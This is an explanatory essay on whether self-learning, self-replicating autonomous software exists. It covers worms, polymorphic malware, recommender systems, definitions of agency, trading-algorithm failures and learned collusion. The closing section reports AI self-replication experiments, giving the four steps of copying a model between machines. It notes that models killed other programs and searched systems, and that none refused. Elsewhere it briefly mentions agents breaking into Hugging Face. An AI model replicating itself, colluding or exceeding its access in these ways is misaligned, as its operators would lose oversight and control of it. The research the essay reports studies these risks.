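Each copy of a true worm contains everything it needs to make the next one, so arresting the author doesn't stop it. It can persist as long as enough vulnerable machines remain. If people remove copies but leave the machines unpatched, the worm can infect them again, and the number of infected machines tends to settle at the level where each copy makes one new copy, on average, before it is removed. In the example with R at 3, two-thirds of the vulnerable devices would be infected at that level.

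Conficker, a worm that appeared in 2008, was still on hundreds of thousands of computers years after its operators abandoned it. It copied itself, it ran on real machines outside a test, and nobody was directing it or could switch it off. If investigators find a program today that meets these three conditions, it is much more likely to be an old worm that nobody has cleaned up than an AI.

Mirai could not spread without its operators' servers, but it has lasted because people keep reusing its published code. According to Censys, a Mirai descendant called Aisuru had more than twice as many known command servers four months after the March seizures as before them. The company warns that its data come from volunteers' reports and show only a rough trend. Censys also cites Nokia's finding that Kimwolf split into more than 20 competing botnets. The authorities had removed particular servers, but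 the vulnerable devices and the demand for attacks remained.

### Malware that changes its own code

Polymorphic malware changes its appearance every time it copies itself. Antivirus software often recognizes malware by a fixed sequence of code, and these changes hide that sequence. The first known polymorphic virus, named 1260, appeared in 1990.

A polymorphic program keeps most of its code encrypted and carries a short unencrypted routine that decrypts the rest when it runs. For each new copy, it encrypts the same code with a new key. In a toy version, shifting each letter of WORM one place along the alphabet gives XPSN, and shifting each letter two places gives YQTO. A scanner that looks for WORM finds neither. More elaborate polymorphic programs also rewrite the decryption routine, for instance by adding instructions that do nothing. Antivirus software can run a suspicious file in a sealed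 environment until it decrypts itself, then look for the familiar code.

The program makes these changes by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on what happened to earlier copies, so they aren't learning, though they may look like it. Even if antivirus software catches a thousand copies, the next one is no better hidden, and once decrypted it does the same thing as the first.

When defenders delete the copies of malware they recognize, the better-disguised copies survive. The malware would evolve if those survivors passed on their disguises, but ordinary polymorphic malware uses a new key for every copy, so a disguise that works is not inherited.

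A botnet can also appear to learn because its operators are improving it. Over seven months, Antonakakis and colleagues collected 1,028 samples of Mirai. The samples contained 48 different password lists, and later versions could attack devices through 11 additional protocols. Synthient captured six versions of Kimwolf's installation commands in December 2025 alone. People had written each new version, but someone watching only the infected devices would have seen a program that kept finding new ways in.

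## What it means for software to learn, and what recommender systems do

Software learns when its own experience changes it in a lasting way that improves its performance on some measure. Tom Mitchell gave a similar definition in a 1997 textbook, and computer scientists still use it.

A chatbot that accepts a correction but repeats the mistake in the next conversation hasn't learned, because the change didn't last. The changes in new versions of Mirai and Kimwolf lasted, but people wrote them, so the software hadn't learned.

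The improvement also has to be measurable, because software can change constantly without getting better. *Mutable Low-Rank Sketches for Retrain-Free Recommendation* (2026) compares methods of predicting how users will rate videos. Each method received 30 batches of about 50,000 new ratings, and its prediction error was measured after every batch. One method, FunkSVD, learned by this measure, as its error fell from 0.827 to 0.809. Another, eALS, did not, because it adjusted its estimates after every batch but ended with the same error it started with, 0.828. The choice of measure also matters, since a news feed can get better at holding people's attention while getting worse at informing them.

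### Retraining weights and keeping notes

The most familiar kind of machine learning is retraining, which changes a model's weights. The training software compares the model's predictions with what happened and adjusts the weights to make the error smaller. Companies train language models this way but usually freeze the weights before releasing them. Talking to a released model doesn't change its weights, although the company may use the conversation to train a later model.

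An AI agent with fixed weights can still learn by keeping notes. Its harness saves what worked and what failed, and gives the relevant parts to the model the next time. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes such a system at the Chinese internet company NetEase, where AI agents look for ways to improve a gaming app's recommender system. The harness stores the code changes, failures and results of earlier experiments, and the agents use them to propose the next one. NetEase later moved the routine work from Claude Opus-class models to cheaper DeepSeek models. Because the notes are stored outside the model, changing the model need not erase them.

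### Following a fixed rule on new data

Software can also respond to new data without learning. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), the social network X filters out posts that are too old, already seen by the viewer or flagged for safety. The filtering rule removes different posts every minute, but it stays the same.

The difference is harder to see when the fixed rule is a trained model and the new data are a user's own clicks. *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026) describes an advertising system that recalculates its summary of a user whenever that user clicks an ad. The user may soon see different ads, although the model's weights have not changed and the system still turns any given history into ads in the same way. But new clicks can't fully replace retraining. The paper reports that a six-month-old version of the model lost 3.40 points of gain,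 and that this was much more damaging than an outdated summary of the user.

### Tierra and Avida

A population of programs can improve even if no single program learns. The programs have to copy themselves with small variations that later copies inherit. Variants that leave more copies then become more common. This is natural selection, and researchers have reproduced it in software since the early 1990s.

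Early attempts failed because random mutations usually destroyed the programs, as Steen Rasmussen of Los Alamos National Laboratory found. The ecologist Thomas Ray then built Tierra, a simulated computer whose instructions he designed so that a random change was much less likely to break a program. He started it with one self-copying program, 80 instructions long. Its descendants competed for memory and processor time, and shorter programs had an advantage because they took less time to copy. Parasites of 45 instructions soon appeared, which had lost the code for copying and used their neighbors' code instead. Tierra eventually produced a 22-instruction program that could copy itself without using another program's code.

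Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and Titus Brown began developing a similar system, Avida, at the California Institute of Technology in 1993. It can reward programs with extra processor time for doing calculations. In an experiment published in 2003, Richard Lenski, Ofria and two colleagues started 50 populations from a program that could copy itself but do no logic. They rewarded nine logical operations, and the hardest one evolved in 23 of the populations. When they rewarded only the hardest operation, it evolved in none of another 50 populations, because programs could evolve it only by building on easier operations that were already useful.

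Software that copies itself and improves over generations has existed for more than thirty years. But the programs in Tierra and Avida consist of instructions that only a simulated computer can run, so a copy on an ordinary machine would do nothing. Ordinary malware runs on real machines, but a random change is likely to break it, so there are few working variants to select from. A language model could make evolution outside a simulation more plausible because it can write changes that have a reasonable chance of working.

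### The recommender loop

Recommender systems are the clearest example of software that learns continually on the internet. A recommender logs what users do, trains a model on the log, scores the items it could show, shows the highest-scoring ones, and logs how users react.

X has published much of the code for its recommender. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe how the 2023 version put together a user's feed. It gathered about 1,500 posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed, and narrowed them down with a simple model. A larger model then estimated the probability of each possible reaction to each remaining post. The score was

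S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where each p is the estimated probability of one reaction and each w is the number of points that X gives that reaction. These points are also called weights, but people choose them, whereas training sets the weights of a model.

In 2023 a reply was worth 13.5 points, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. In August 2026 X published new values, with a reply worth 5. The table shows how that cut would change the scores of two posts with invented probabilities if the other two values stayed the same.

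| | Reply | Repost | Like | Score, reply worth 13.5 | Score, reply worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 2% | 5% | 20% | 0.420 | 0.250 |
| Post B | 0.5% | 10% | 40% | 0.368 | 0.325 |

Post A ranks first under the old values, and post B ranks first under the new ones. The feed has changed, but the model hasn't learned anything, because its estimates are the same.

Learning changes the estimates. In a very simple model, a single number z represents how much one user likes cooking videos, and the estimated probability that the user will like the next one is

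p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

After the user has seen the video, the system updates z:

new z = old z + 0.5 × (y − p)

Here y is 1 if the user liked the video and 0 if not. The learning rate, 0.5, determines how far one reaction moves the estimate. Suppose z is −1, so p is 0.27. If the user likes the video, z rises to −1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.27), or about −0.63, and p rises to 0.35. If the user scrolls past, z falls to about −1.13 and p to 0.24. A real system adjusts many numbers at once, but it also moves them in the direction that would have made the last prediction more accurate.

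This small update can affect what the system learns next. Suppose a football video has an estimated probability of 0.30, which ranks it above the cooking video before the update and below it afterward. The system now shows more cooking and logs more reactions to cooking, while its estimate for football doesn't change because it has no new evidence. The log therefore reflects the system's earlier choices as well as the user's tastes. Engineers can reduce the problem by sometimes showing items that the model would not have picked.

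### Learning within minutes

Older recommenders trained on batches of stored data, so they were always somewhat out of date. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes how ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, shortened the delay. Its software pairs each user action with the information the model had when it showed the item. This can take days, since a user may not buy an item right after seeing it. The training servers update the model with each pair as it arrives. About once a minute, they send the numbers that have changed for particular users and items to the servers that answer requests. They send the parts of the model that all users share once a day, because those parts change more slowly.

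To test whether frequent updates helped, ByteDance's researchers used a public record of seven days of ad clicks. They trained a model on the first five days and divided the other two into short periods. The model predicted the clicks in each period before training on them, so it could not do well by memorizing the answers. The researchers measured how often the model scored a randomly chosen ad that somebody clicked above one that nobody clicked. Guessing would score 50 percent. A model that stopped learning after the first five days scored about 79.4 percent, compared with 79.66 percent for updates every five hours and 79.80 percent for updates every half hour.

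That is clear evidence of learning, though the gain is small. In a live test on one of ByteDance's ad models, Liu and colleagues report daily improvements of 14 to 18 percent on the same kind of measure. They don't give the underlying scores, so it is hard to say why the live gain was so much larger.

*TAGR* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example, a recommender for live shopping ads on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. It is part of an advertising system with more than 400 million daily users. The recommender trains continually on new reactions and periodically sends the updated model to the servers that pick the ads. It also recalculates the code that represents each active ad every minute, because the seller may have moved on to another product. The set of possible codes stays the same, so this second process applies a fixed rule to new data. A user could not tell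 which of the two processes had changed the ads.

Kuaishou tried the system on 10 percent of its traffic, more than 40 million users, for several weeks. Revenue was 16.1 percent higher than with the older recommender. The two systems also differed in design, so the increase can't be attributed to continual training alone.

### Who controls a recommender

People decide what a recommender should get better at, and they often revise those choices. At Kuaishou, a training example counts for more if the user went on to buy something, if the user is valuable to advertisers, or if the ad brings in more money. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that platforms frequently adjust the values in their ranking formulas, and that Twitter (now X) had already done so once since publishing its code.

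People also usually decide which version runs. Companies test a new design on a small share of users before giving it to everyone. *UniFormer* (2026), for example, reports a seven-day test by Kuaishou on 5 percent of traffic, in which watch time in the main app rose 0.7 percent.

AI agents are taking over some of this work. At NetEase, they propose changes, write the code, train the models and evaluate them on stored data. Several months of logs contained 1,586 completed evaluations. Engineers still chose which candidates to test on users, and people then reviewed whether to release a candidate to all users. Nine of these reviews recorded improvements. According to Zhang and colleagues, Google and Kuaishou have built systems that extend the automation to tests on live users. If this continues, a recommender's developers may know less and less about why it works as it does, though they would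 still own the servers.

A company can stop the training and keep using the last version, go back to an earlier version, or shut the service down. It may be reluctant because the recommender earns money, but nothing in the software prevents these steps.

### Why a feed can seem to have intentions

A feed responds to what a user does, often within minutes, and can keep pushing in one direction for weeks. People usually assume that someone intends such behavior, and they don't always suspect the software. In a 2015 study of 40 Facebook users by Motahhare Eslami and colleagues, more than half did not know that an algorithm selected the posts in their feed. When posts were missing, participants often assumed that their friends had decided to exclude them.

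A simple formula can also produce a pattern that looks like an agenda. Li and Gao tested whether X's scoring formula helps posts that link to low-credibility news sites. They rebuilt the 2023 recommender, calibrated it to posts about the 2024 US election, and simulated how posts would spread under different scoring rules. Among posts with the same total reactions, replies made up 33.0 percent of reactions to posts linking to low-credibility sites, compared with 46.4 percent for high-credibility sites. X's formula adds all reactions together, so a post can make up for a lack of replies with enough likes and reposts.

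Li and Gao then tried a rule that lowers a post's score if the model predicts few replies and quotes. At one setting, the share of views going to low-credibility posts fell by 8.1 percent and the share going to high-credibility posts rose by 6.4 percent. Neither rule used any information about a site's credibility. If dubious stories do better than expected on X, adding up the reactions would be enough to explain it, even if nobody designed the system to promote them.

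The study is a simulation, so it can't show how real users would have behaved under the new rule. About 97 percent of the posts in the data had no credibility label. X's formula narrowed the lead of high-credibility posts, but they still scored higher on average. The new rule did not push down posts with misleading claims any more than other posts, which means it works on patterns of reaction to posts and has little to do with whether their claims are true.

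Users who sense a purpose behind their feed are partly right, because the company that runs it has one. The software is only built to increase a score that the company chose.

### Which conditions a recommender meets

A large recommender system learns, runs on real machines outside a test, and selects items for hundreds of millions of people without anyone approving each choice. But an operator sets its objective and can switch it off, so it does not meet the condition of acting without an operator.

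A recommender system doesn't copy itself either. Monolith's training servers send new numbers to other servers every minute, but the company set up both groups, and the servers that receive the numbers can't set up new ones. A recommender also depends on people to pay for electricity and replace broken machines, and it wouldn't move elsewhere if they stopped.

### Inherited learning

The claim that a "self-learning" AI is spreading across the internet has to mean inherited learning, in which one copy passes what it learns to its successors and this changes what they do. If one copy of a worm learned to avoid the security software on its computer but was deleted before passing this on, the next copy would start from the same point as the first.

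Copies could in principle inherit retrained weights, but training a model takes far more memory and computing power than running it, and even running it is too much for many devices.

Learning through notes would be much easier. If an agent discovered that a certain brand of camera accepts a certain password, it could add a line to a text file, and every later copy could read it. Mirai's copies never added to their password list this way. Anthropic has already tested whether model instances benefit from notes that other instances leave them. If a note is wrong, later copies can inherit the mistake.

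Selection could also improve a spreading program over many generations, as it did in Tierra, without any single copy learning.

Inherited learning should make later copies better than earlier ones at tasks that no copy has seen before. A growing number of infections is not evidence of such learning, since a worm that never changes also spreads to more and more machines as long as R is above 1. Later copies might do better only because they are running on faster computers or because an operator sent them an update. A fair comparison gives early and late copies the same new tasks on identical machines, and also tests the late copies without what they inherited.

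The tasks have to be fresh because a process that keeps its best results can seem to improve when nothing has changed. NetEase had this problem with its own agents. Whenever a new version of the recommender scored higher than the current one on stored data, the system adopted it as the version to beat. Some of those versions had scored higher only by chance, but the recorded score kept rising. Zhang and colleagues call this a "KEEP ratchet".

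Suppose every version is equally good, but random error shifts each test score by about one point (normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1). The best of 10 scores will be about 1.5 points too high on average, and the best of 100 about 2.5 points too high. Someone tracking the best score so far would see steady progress, but on a new test the hundredth version would do no better on average than the first.

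## What it means for software to act on its own, and what trading algorithms do

People call software autonomous for three reasons. An *unattended* program runs without a person approving each step. A *goal-directed* program chooses how to reach a goal, whoever set it. An *independent* program keeps running without an operator to pay for, repair or direct it. A program can have any one of these properties without the other two.

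| Program | Unattended | Goal-directed | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A backup that runs every night | yes | no | no |
| A coding agent that asks permission before each command | no | yes | no |
| A 1990s virus in Word documents | no | no | yes |
| Conficker, after its operators abandoned it | yes | no | yes |
| The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face | yes | yes | no |

The Word virus is in this table because nobody had to maintain it and its author couldn't call it back, even though people had a part in spreading it. Later versions of Word asked readers whether to enable the small programs, called macros, inside a document. The virus ran only if they clicked yes, so a person approved each infection, usually without realizing it.

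A program acts without an operator only if it is both unattended and independent. News reports mostly show that a program was unattended or goal-directed, because observers can tell that much from its actions. Whether it was independent depends on the people and money behind it, which are harder to see.

Independence is also a matter of degree. Conficker ran on electricity that the owners of infected computers paid for, but those owners weren't trying to keep it running, and each could remove only the copies on their own machines. A large AI model needs far more computing power than Conficker did, so somebody is more likely to notice the cost and shut the model down.

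### Agents and ordinary programs

Computer scientists have put more effort into defining an agent than into defining independence. By the mid-1990s "agent" had become a fashionable word for software, and some definitions were so broad that every program qualified. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, proposed a narrower one. An autonomous agent, in their definition, is a system that

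- is situated in an environment and is part of it,
- senses that environment and acts on it over time,
- does so in pursuit of its own agenda, and
- acts in a way that affects what it senses later.

A payroll program doesn't qualify as an agent because the checks it prints don't normally change the data it reads next. It also runs once and then stops until somebody starts it again. A thermostat does qualify, since it reads the temperature, switches the heating and then reads a temperature that the heating has changed. Franklin and Graesser accept that a thermostat is an agent, and they classify computer viruses as software agents too.

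An agent's "own agenda" can be a goal its designer built in, so an autonomous agent in this sense may still have an operator. Franklin and Graesser mention independence only when noting that users may be unable to call back agents that move around the internet. By their definition, autonomous agents have been on the internet for decades.

### Orseau's comparison of agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, replaced the checklist with a comparison of predictions. A *device* description gives the system's response to each situation, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". An *agent* description gives a goal and predicts that the system will usually do whatever best serves it. An observer who starts with even odds can then apply Bayes' rule to the system's behavior:

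P(agent) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the observed behavior under the agent descriptions, taken together, and D is its probability under the device descriptions.

The researchers tried this on a triangle that moved around a small grid containing four colored balloons. A simplified case shows how the calculation works. Suppose the triangle makes five moves, each in a situation it has not been in before, and each the single best move toward the magenta balloon. The device model has to learn the triangle's response to each situation separately. Since it has no data on any of these five, it gives each of the four directions a probability of 1/4:

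D = (1/4)⁵ = 1/1,024

The agent model starts with a probability of 1/4 that the magenta balloon is the goal. It makes no assumption about how reliably the triangle picks the best move, so the first good move has a probability of 1/2. Each good move makes another more likely, and the probability rises to 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6:

A = 1/4 × (1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × 5/6) = 1/24

This leaves out the other three balloons, which could only make A larger. P(agent) is then about 98 percent. The agent model does better because one guess about the goal accounts for all five moves.

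In one test, the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon. Orseau and colleagues report the results as negative logarithms, where a lower number means a better prediction. The device model scored 18.16 and the agent model 11.31, a difference of 6.85, so the behavior was e^6.85, or about 940, times as probable under the agent model. When the triangle ran in circles, the device model predicted its movement much better. When it moved at random for 100 steps, neither model predicted it well, but the device model was favored with a probability of 92 percent.

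The result also depends on which descriptions the observer includes. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned around and went to a different one. The device model did better than an agent model that assumed a single goal, but much worse than one that allowed the goal to change.

### Kenton's test of adaptation

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A policy is the rule that links what a system observes to what it does. They argue that a method which looks only at what a system does may mistake a rock for an agent, since a rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe as well as a valve designed for the job.

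Their example is a mouse on the middle square of three. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. There is ice on the floor, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75 percent of the time and slips to the opposite side otherwise. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose somebody makes the floor so slippery that the mouse ends up on the wrong side 75 percent of the time. The two chances swap. A mouse that discovers this over repeated trials and starts choosing left is an agent. A mouse that keeps choosing right is not, even though its behavior was ideal before the change.

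A thermostat fails this test because, if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Likewise, they generally don't count trained software as an agent if its policy no longer changes after training, but they do count the training process that produced it.

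An AI agent built on a language model is harder to classify. Its weights are fixed, but it can read an error message and try another approach. This could count as a new policy or as part of a fixed policy that already covered the error. The definition doesn't settle which, so the answer may depend on where the observer draws the boundary of the system.

### Execution and market-making algorithms

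Automated trading is a good place to apply these tests because the programs run unattended and regulators have examined some of their failures in detail. Two common types of trading program do different jobs.

An *execution algorithm* carries out a large order that somebody has already decided on. If a fund sold a billion dollars' worth of shares at once, it would push the price down and get less for them. The algorithm therefore splits this parent order into many small child orders and sends them to the market over time. It may limit its sales by price, time or volume, for example by selling no more than a set percentage of what other people are trading.

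A *market-making algorithm* offers to buy and to sell the same thing. It might bid $9.99 for a share and ask $10.01, and earn two cents whenever it completes both trades. The firm can lose money if the price falls while it holds shares, so these programs usually keep their holdings small. In a turbulent market they can widen the gap between the two prices, offer to trade fewer shares or stop making offers altogether.

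### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing about $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Staff at two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash and wrote a report, which MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) excerpts in an edited summary.

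Traders were already nervous about European debt. By 2:30 p.m., offers to buy the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index, had fallen by 55 percent since the morning. At 2:32 a mutual fund company started an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set it to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and it sold all the contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

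High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very fast and hold positions briefly, probably bought many of the first contracts. At 2:41 they began selling them to reduce their holdings. Their trading raised the volume, and the fund's algorithm responded by selling faster.

The flaw in this rule is that trading volume can rise without any new buyers. For example, if traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, the algorithm sells 900 in the next. If they then pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 40,000, it sells 3,600. Something similar happened at 2:45, when high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell 1.7 percent in those seconds.

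At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Some buyers returned, and the price began to recover. The fund's algorithm kept selling until about 2:51, by which time prices were rising quickly.

Individual shares had a separate crisis. When prices fell sharply, many firms' trading systems paused automatically so that people could check what was happening. Some firms then widened their quotes, and others left the market. Exchanges required market makers to keep quoting, so many had left placeholder prices they never expected anyone to accept. With no other buyers or sellers left, some orders went through at a penny a share and others at $100,000. Exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades whose prices differed by at least 60 percent from those before the crash.

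Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". Slides for *The Flash Crash*, a study of E-Mini trading records, partly support him, concluding that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded much as they had on the previous three days. This is compatible with the regulators' account, because trading a lot while holding little can be harmless in a calm market but leave a falling one with few buyers.

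No program had a plan to crash the market. The fund's algorithm counts as an agent under Franklin and Graesser's definition, because it sensed trading volume and its own sales changed that volume. Under Orseau's comparison, it would probably be better described as a device. The rule "sell 9 percent of the last minute's volume" closely predicts its behavior, while the goal "get a good price for the fund" wrongly predicts that it would slow down as the price fell. It also fails Kenton's test, because it kept the same rule when its sales began to have a very different effect.

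### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American brokerage, handled about a tenth of the trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of an error in its order router, the program that split orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error back nine years.

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the router's servers.
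2. In 2005 programmers moved the part of the code that counted how many shares of a parent order had already traded. This count told Power Peg when to stop. Nobody tested the old function again.
3. In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician updated seven of the eight servers and missed the last, and no one checked.
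4. On the morning of 1 August, Knight's systems sent 97 emails to staff that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". These messages weren't designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
5. When orders with the reused setting reached the eighth server, they started Power Peg. Without the count, it kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete.
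6. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers. Those servers still had Power Peg as well, so they began to make the same mistake.

In 45 minutes, the faulty code turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It later paid $12 million to settle charges that it lacked adequate safeguards (SEC, 2013).

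To an outsider, the router might have seemed to be pursuing its own strategy, and the problem got worse when people tried to stop it. Both effects came from old code running as written. The software was never independent, because Knight owned the servers and could have disconnected them at any time during the 45 minutes it ran unattended. But Knight had no clear procedure for deciding when to do so.

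### Traders that learn to collude

The programs in both failures followed rules that people had written. Trading software can also learn its own strategy, and in simulations, several such programs can end up behaving like a cartel.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, built a simulated market in which several programs receive accurate information about an asset's value and can profit by trading on it. But large orders move the price toward that value, which leaves less profit for every program. The programs would earn more together if they all traded cautiously, though any one of them may gain by trading more.

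Each program uses Q-learning, a simple method that keeps an estimate, Q, of how much each possible order will earn in each situation. After every trade it updates the estimate for the order it just placed:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + γ × best Q in the next situation)

The number α sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and γ sets how much future profit counts. The program usually places the order with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another at random. It can't send messages to the other programs, and it responds only to the asset's value and to the price and value in the previous round. Even so, the programs settled on cautious trading and earned more than they would have by competing.

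Dou and colleagues found two ways this can happen. When there is little random trading and prices are slow to reflect the asset's value, the programs learn something like a threat. They trade cautiously as long as the price stays near its usual level. If it moves far away, which may mean that one of them has traded more, they all trade aggressively for a while and everyone's profits drop, so a program that breaks the pattern ends up worse off.

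When random trading is heavy, the programs learn no threat. They make a mistake that happens to suit them all. Suppose a cautious order always earns 8, while an aggressive one earns either 30 or −10 with equal probability, so it earns 10 on average. A program has the correct estimates, 8 and 10, and α is 0.5. To keep things simple, γ is zero. If the next aggressive order loses 10, its estimate falls to

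0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0

The program now chooses the cautious order. Once it has stopped experimenting, it never tries the aggressive order again, so it gets no new results to show that the earlier one was bad luck. A lucky result has no such lasting effect, because the program keeps placing aggressive orders until it gets bad results. If all the programs make this mistake, they all trade cautiously and earn more. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

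Researchers can't tell from profits alone whether collusion is based on the threat or the mistake, but they can tell by changing the market. With less random trading, collusion based on threats gets stronger because the programs can read the price more clearly, while collusion based on the mistake gets weaker because bad luck is rarer. Researchers can also force one program to break the pattern and see whether the others punish it. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026), which studies learning programs that execute large orders, reports that such tests in simulated electricity markets sometimes revealed periods of punishment followed by a return to normal.

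Collusion has also appeared in other simulated markets. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) reports that bidders sustained profits above the competitive level "despite never being instructed or designed to collude", especially when the power network limited supply. The paper calls its results an alarm bell and says they are not conclusive. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) traces the recent research to a 2020 study by Emilio Calvano and three colleagues, in which two simulated sellers learned to punish price cuts and then return to high prices. Later studies showed that too little exploration by the programs, or the learning rule itself, can produce similar outcomes.

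These results may not carry over to real markets. Dou and colleagues gave every program the same algorithm and settings, and they describe their work as a proof of concept. Most other studies have also used identical programs, often only two, and economists expect collusion to be harder with more firms. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites substantial evidence that pricing algorithms raise prices in practice. But higher prices are weaker evidence that the algorithms have learned to collude, because people also choose and adjust the algorithms.

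Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion." He argues that colluding means having a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues say there was no agreement or intent. He has a point about the artificial stupidity, where each program has only given up on a profitable order too soon. The word fits the threats better, because the programs respond to each other in the way that keeps a human cartel together. But the dispute is about what to call the behavior and doesn't change the simulated profits.

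A program that is still learning would at least roughly pass Kenton's test, because it changes its policy when its orders start to earn different amounts. But the researchers set its goal and can end the simulation at any time.

### Can anything be described as an agent?

"The programs punish each other" describes the programs in terms of goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance, in which we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Such descriptions are easy to apply, so we could also say that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground, or that the market "wanted" to crash in 2010. If everything can be an agent, we seem to learn nothing about a program by calling it one.

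Orseau and colleagues accept that every physical system can be described in this way, but they reply that some descriptions predict better, or predict equally well with fewer assumptions. Saying that a stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why a thrown stone follows a curve, while Newton's laws predict the curve. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "keep the room near 20 degrees" and "switch on the heating below 20 degrees" are about equally simple and predict the same behavior.

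Describing a program by its goal is much more useful for AlphaGo, which learned to play the board game Go at a high level. Part of AlphaGo is a network that can pick a strong move without looking ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and gives an opponent reason to expect good moves.

Somebody who could do the network's arithmetic by hand wouldn't need to think of it as having a goal to predict its moves, since the numbers determine every one. So how useful it is to describe the network as an agent depends partly on what the observer knows and can calculate. This makes agency less objective than a program's size or speed, but some descriptions are still better than others. Observers who consider the same descriptions and watch the same behavior will usually come to agree as they see more of it.

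The comparison is useful for claims about malware. Mirai's list of 62 logins predicts the behavior of infected devices better than the claim "Mirai wants to spread." That claim predicts that infected devices will look for new victims, but it also suggests that they would try new passwords when the old ones stopped working, which they never did.

Another program might be better described by its goal. That would be evidence that the program is goal-directed, but it would not show that it is independent.

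## What AI models have done in replication tests

AI models have copied themselves in several experiments since late 2024. The early tests covered only whether a model could install a second copy of itself on a computer it was allowed to use. By 2026 researchers were also testing whether models could break into the computer first, and whether the copies could make further copies. In every test the researchers did part of the work that a program spreading on the internet would have to do on its own.

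### Copying on request

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University connected two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, to a harness and told each to replicate. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) reports that Llama produced a separate running copy of itself in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine of ten. With so few trials, Qwen's lead may be luck. If both models had a true success rate of 70 percent, a gap of at least four successes would occur in about one in twelve such comparisons. The blogger bernardogv points out in *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* that neither model ever refused the task.

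The same group tested 32 models the following March. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, describe a harness that let each model type commands on a computer and read the results. Before each command, the model had to write down what it understood, what was missing and what it planned to do over the next three steps. The researchers didn't tell it how to replicate, but the job had four parts:

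1. Log in to a second device that the model was allowed to use.
2. Transfer the model's weights and the code of the harness.
3. Install whatever software was missing and start the model.
4. Start the harness, so that the new agent could accept instructions.

A trial succeeded if the new model and harness were both running and answered queries. Eleven of the 32 models managed this at least once in ten trials. The smallest of these had about 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer. The success rate rose with size, from 10 percent of trials at 14 billion parameters to 70 percent at 123 billion. More than 11 of the models may be capable of replicating, because a model that succeeds one time in ten has a 35 percent chance of failing all ten trials.

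Some models dealt with obstacles in ways the researchers had not expected, such as shutting down other programs that were in the way or searching the system for useful information.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had recently tested stronger models and reported that they posed little risk of self-replication. Pan and colleagues suspect that the harness explains part of the difference in results, and they complain that the companies published too little about their own harnesses for anyone to check. The tasks also differed. The companies tested a range of separate skills, while the Fudan models only had to copy themselves between isolated environments on a single physical server. Because the login was arranged in advance, this mostly involved moving files and installing software. A weaker model could pass this test even if a stronger one failed some of the companies' tasks.

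Pan and colleagues left out models such as OpenAI's o1, because the copies would still have depended on the company's servers.

### The skills a replicator would need

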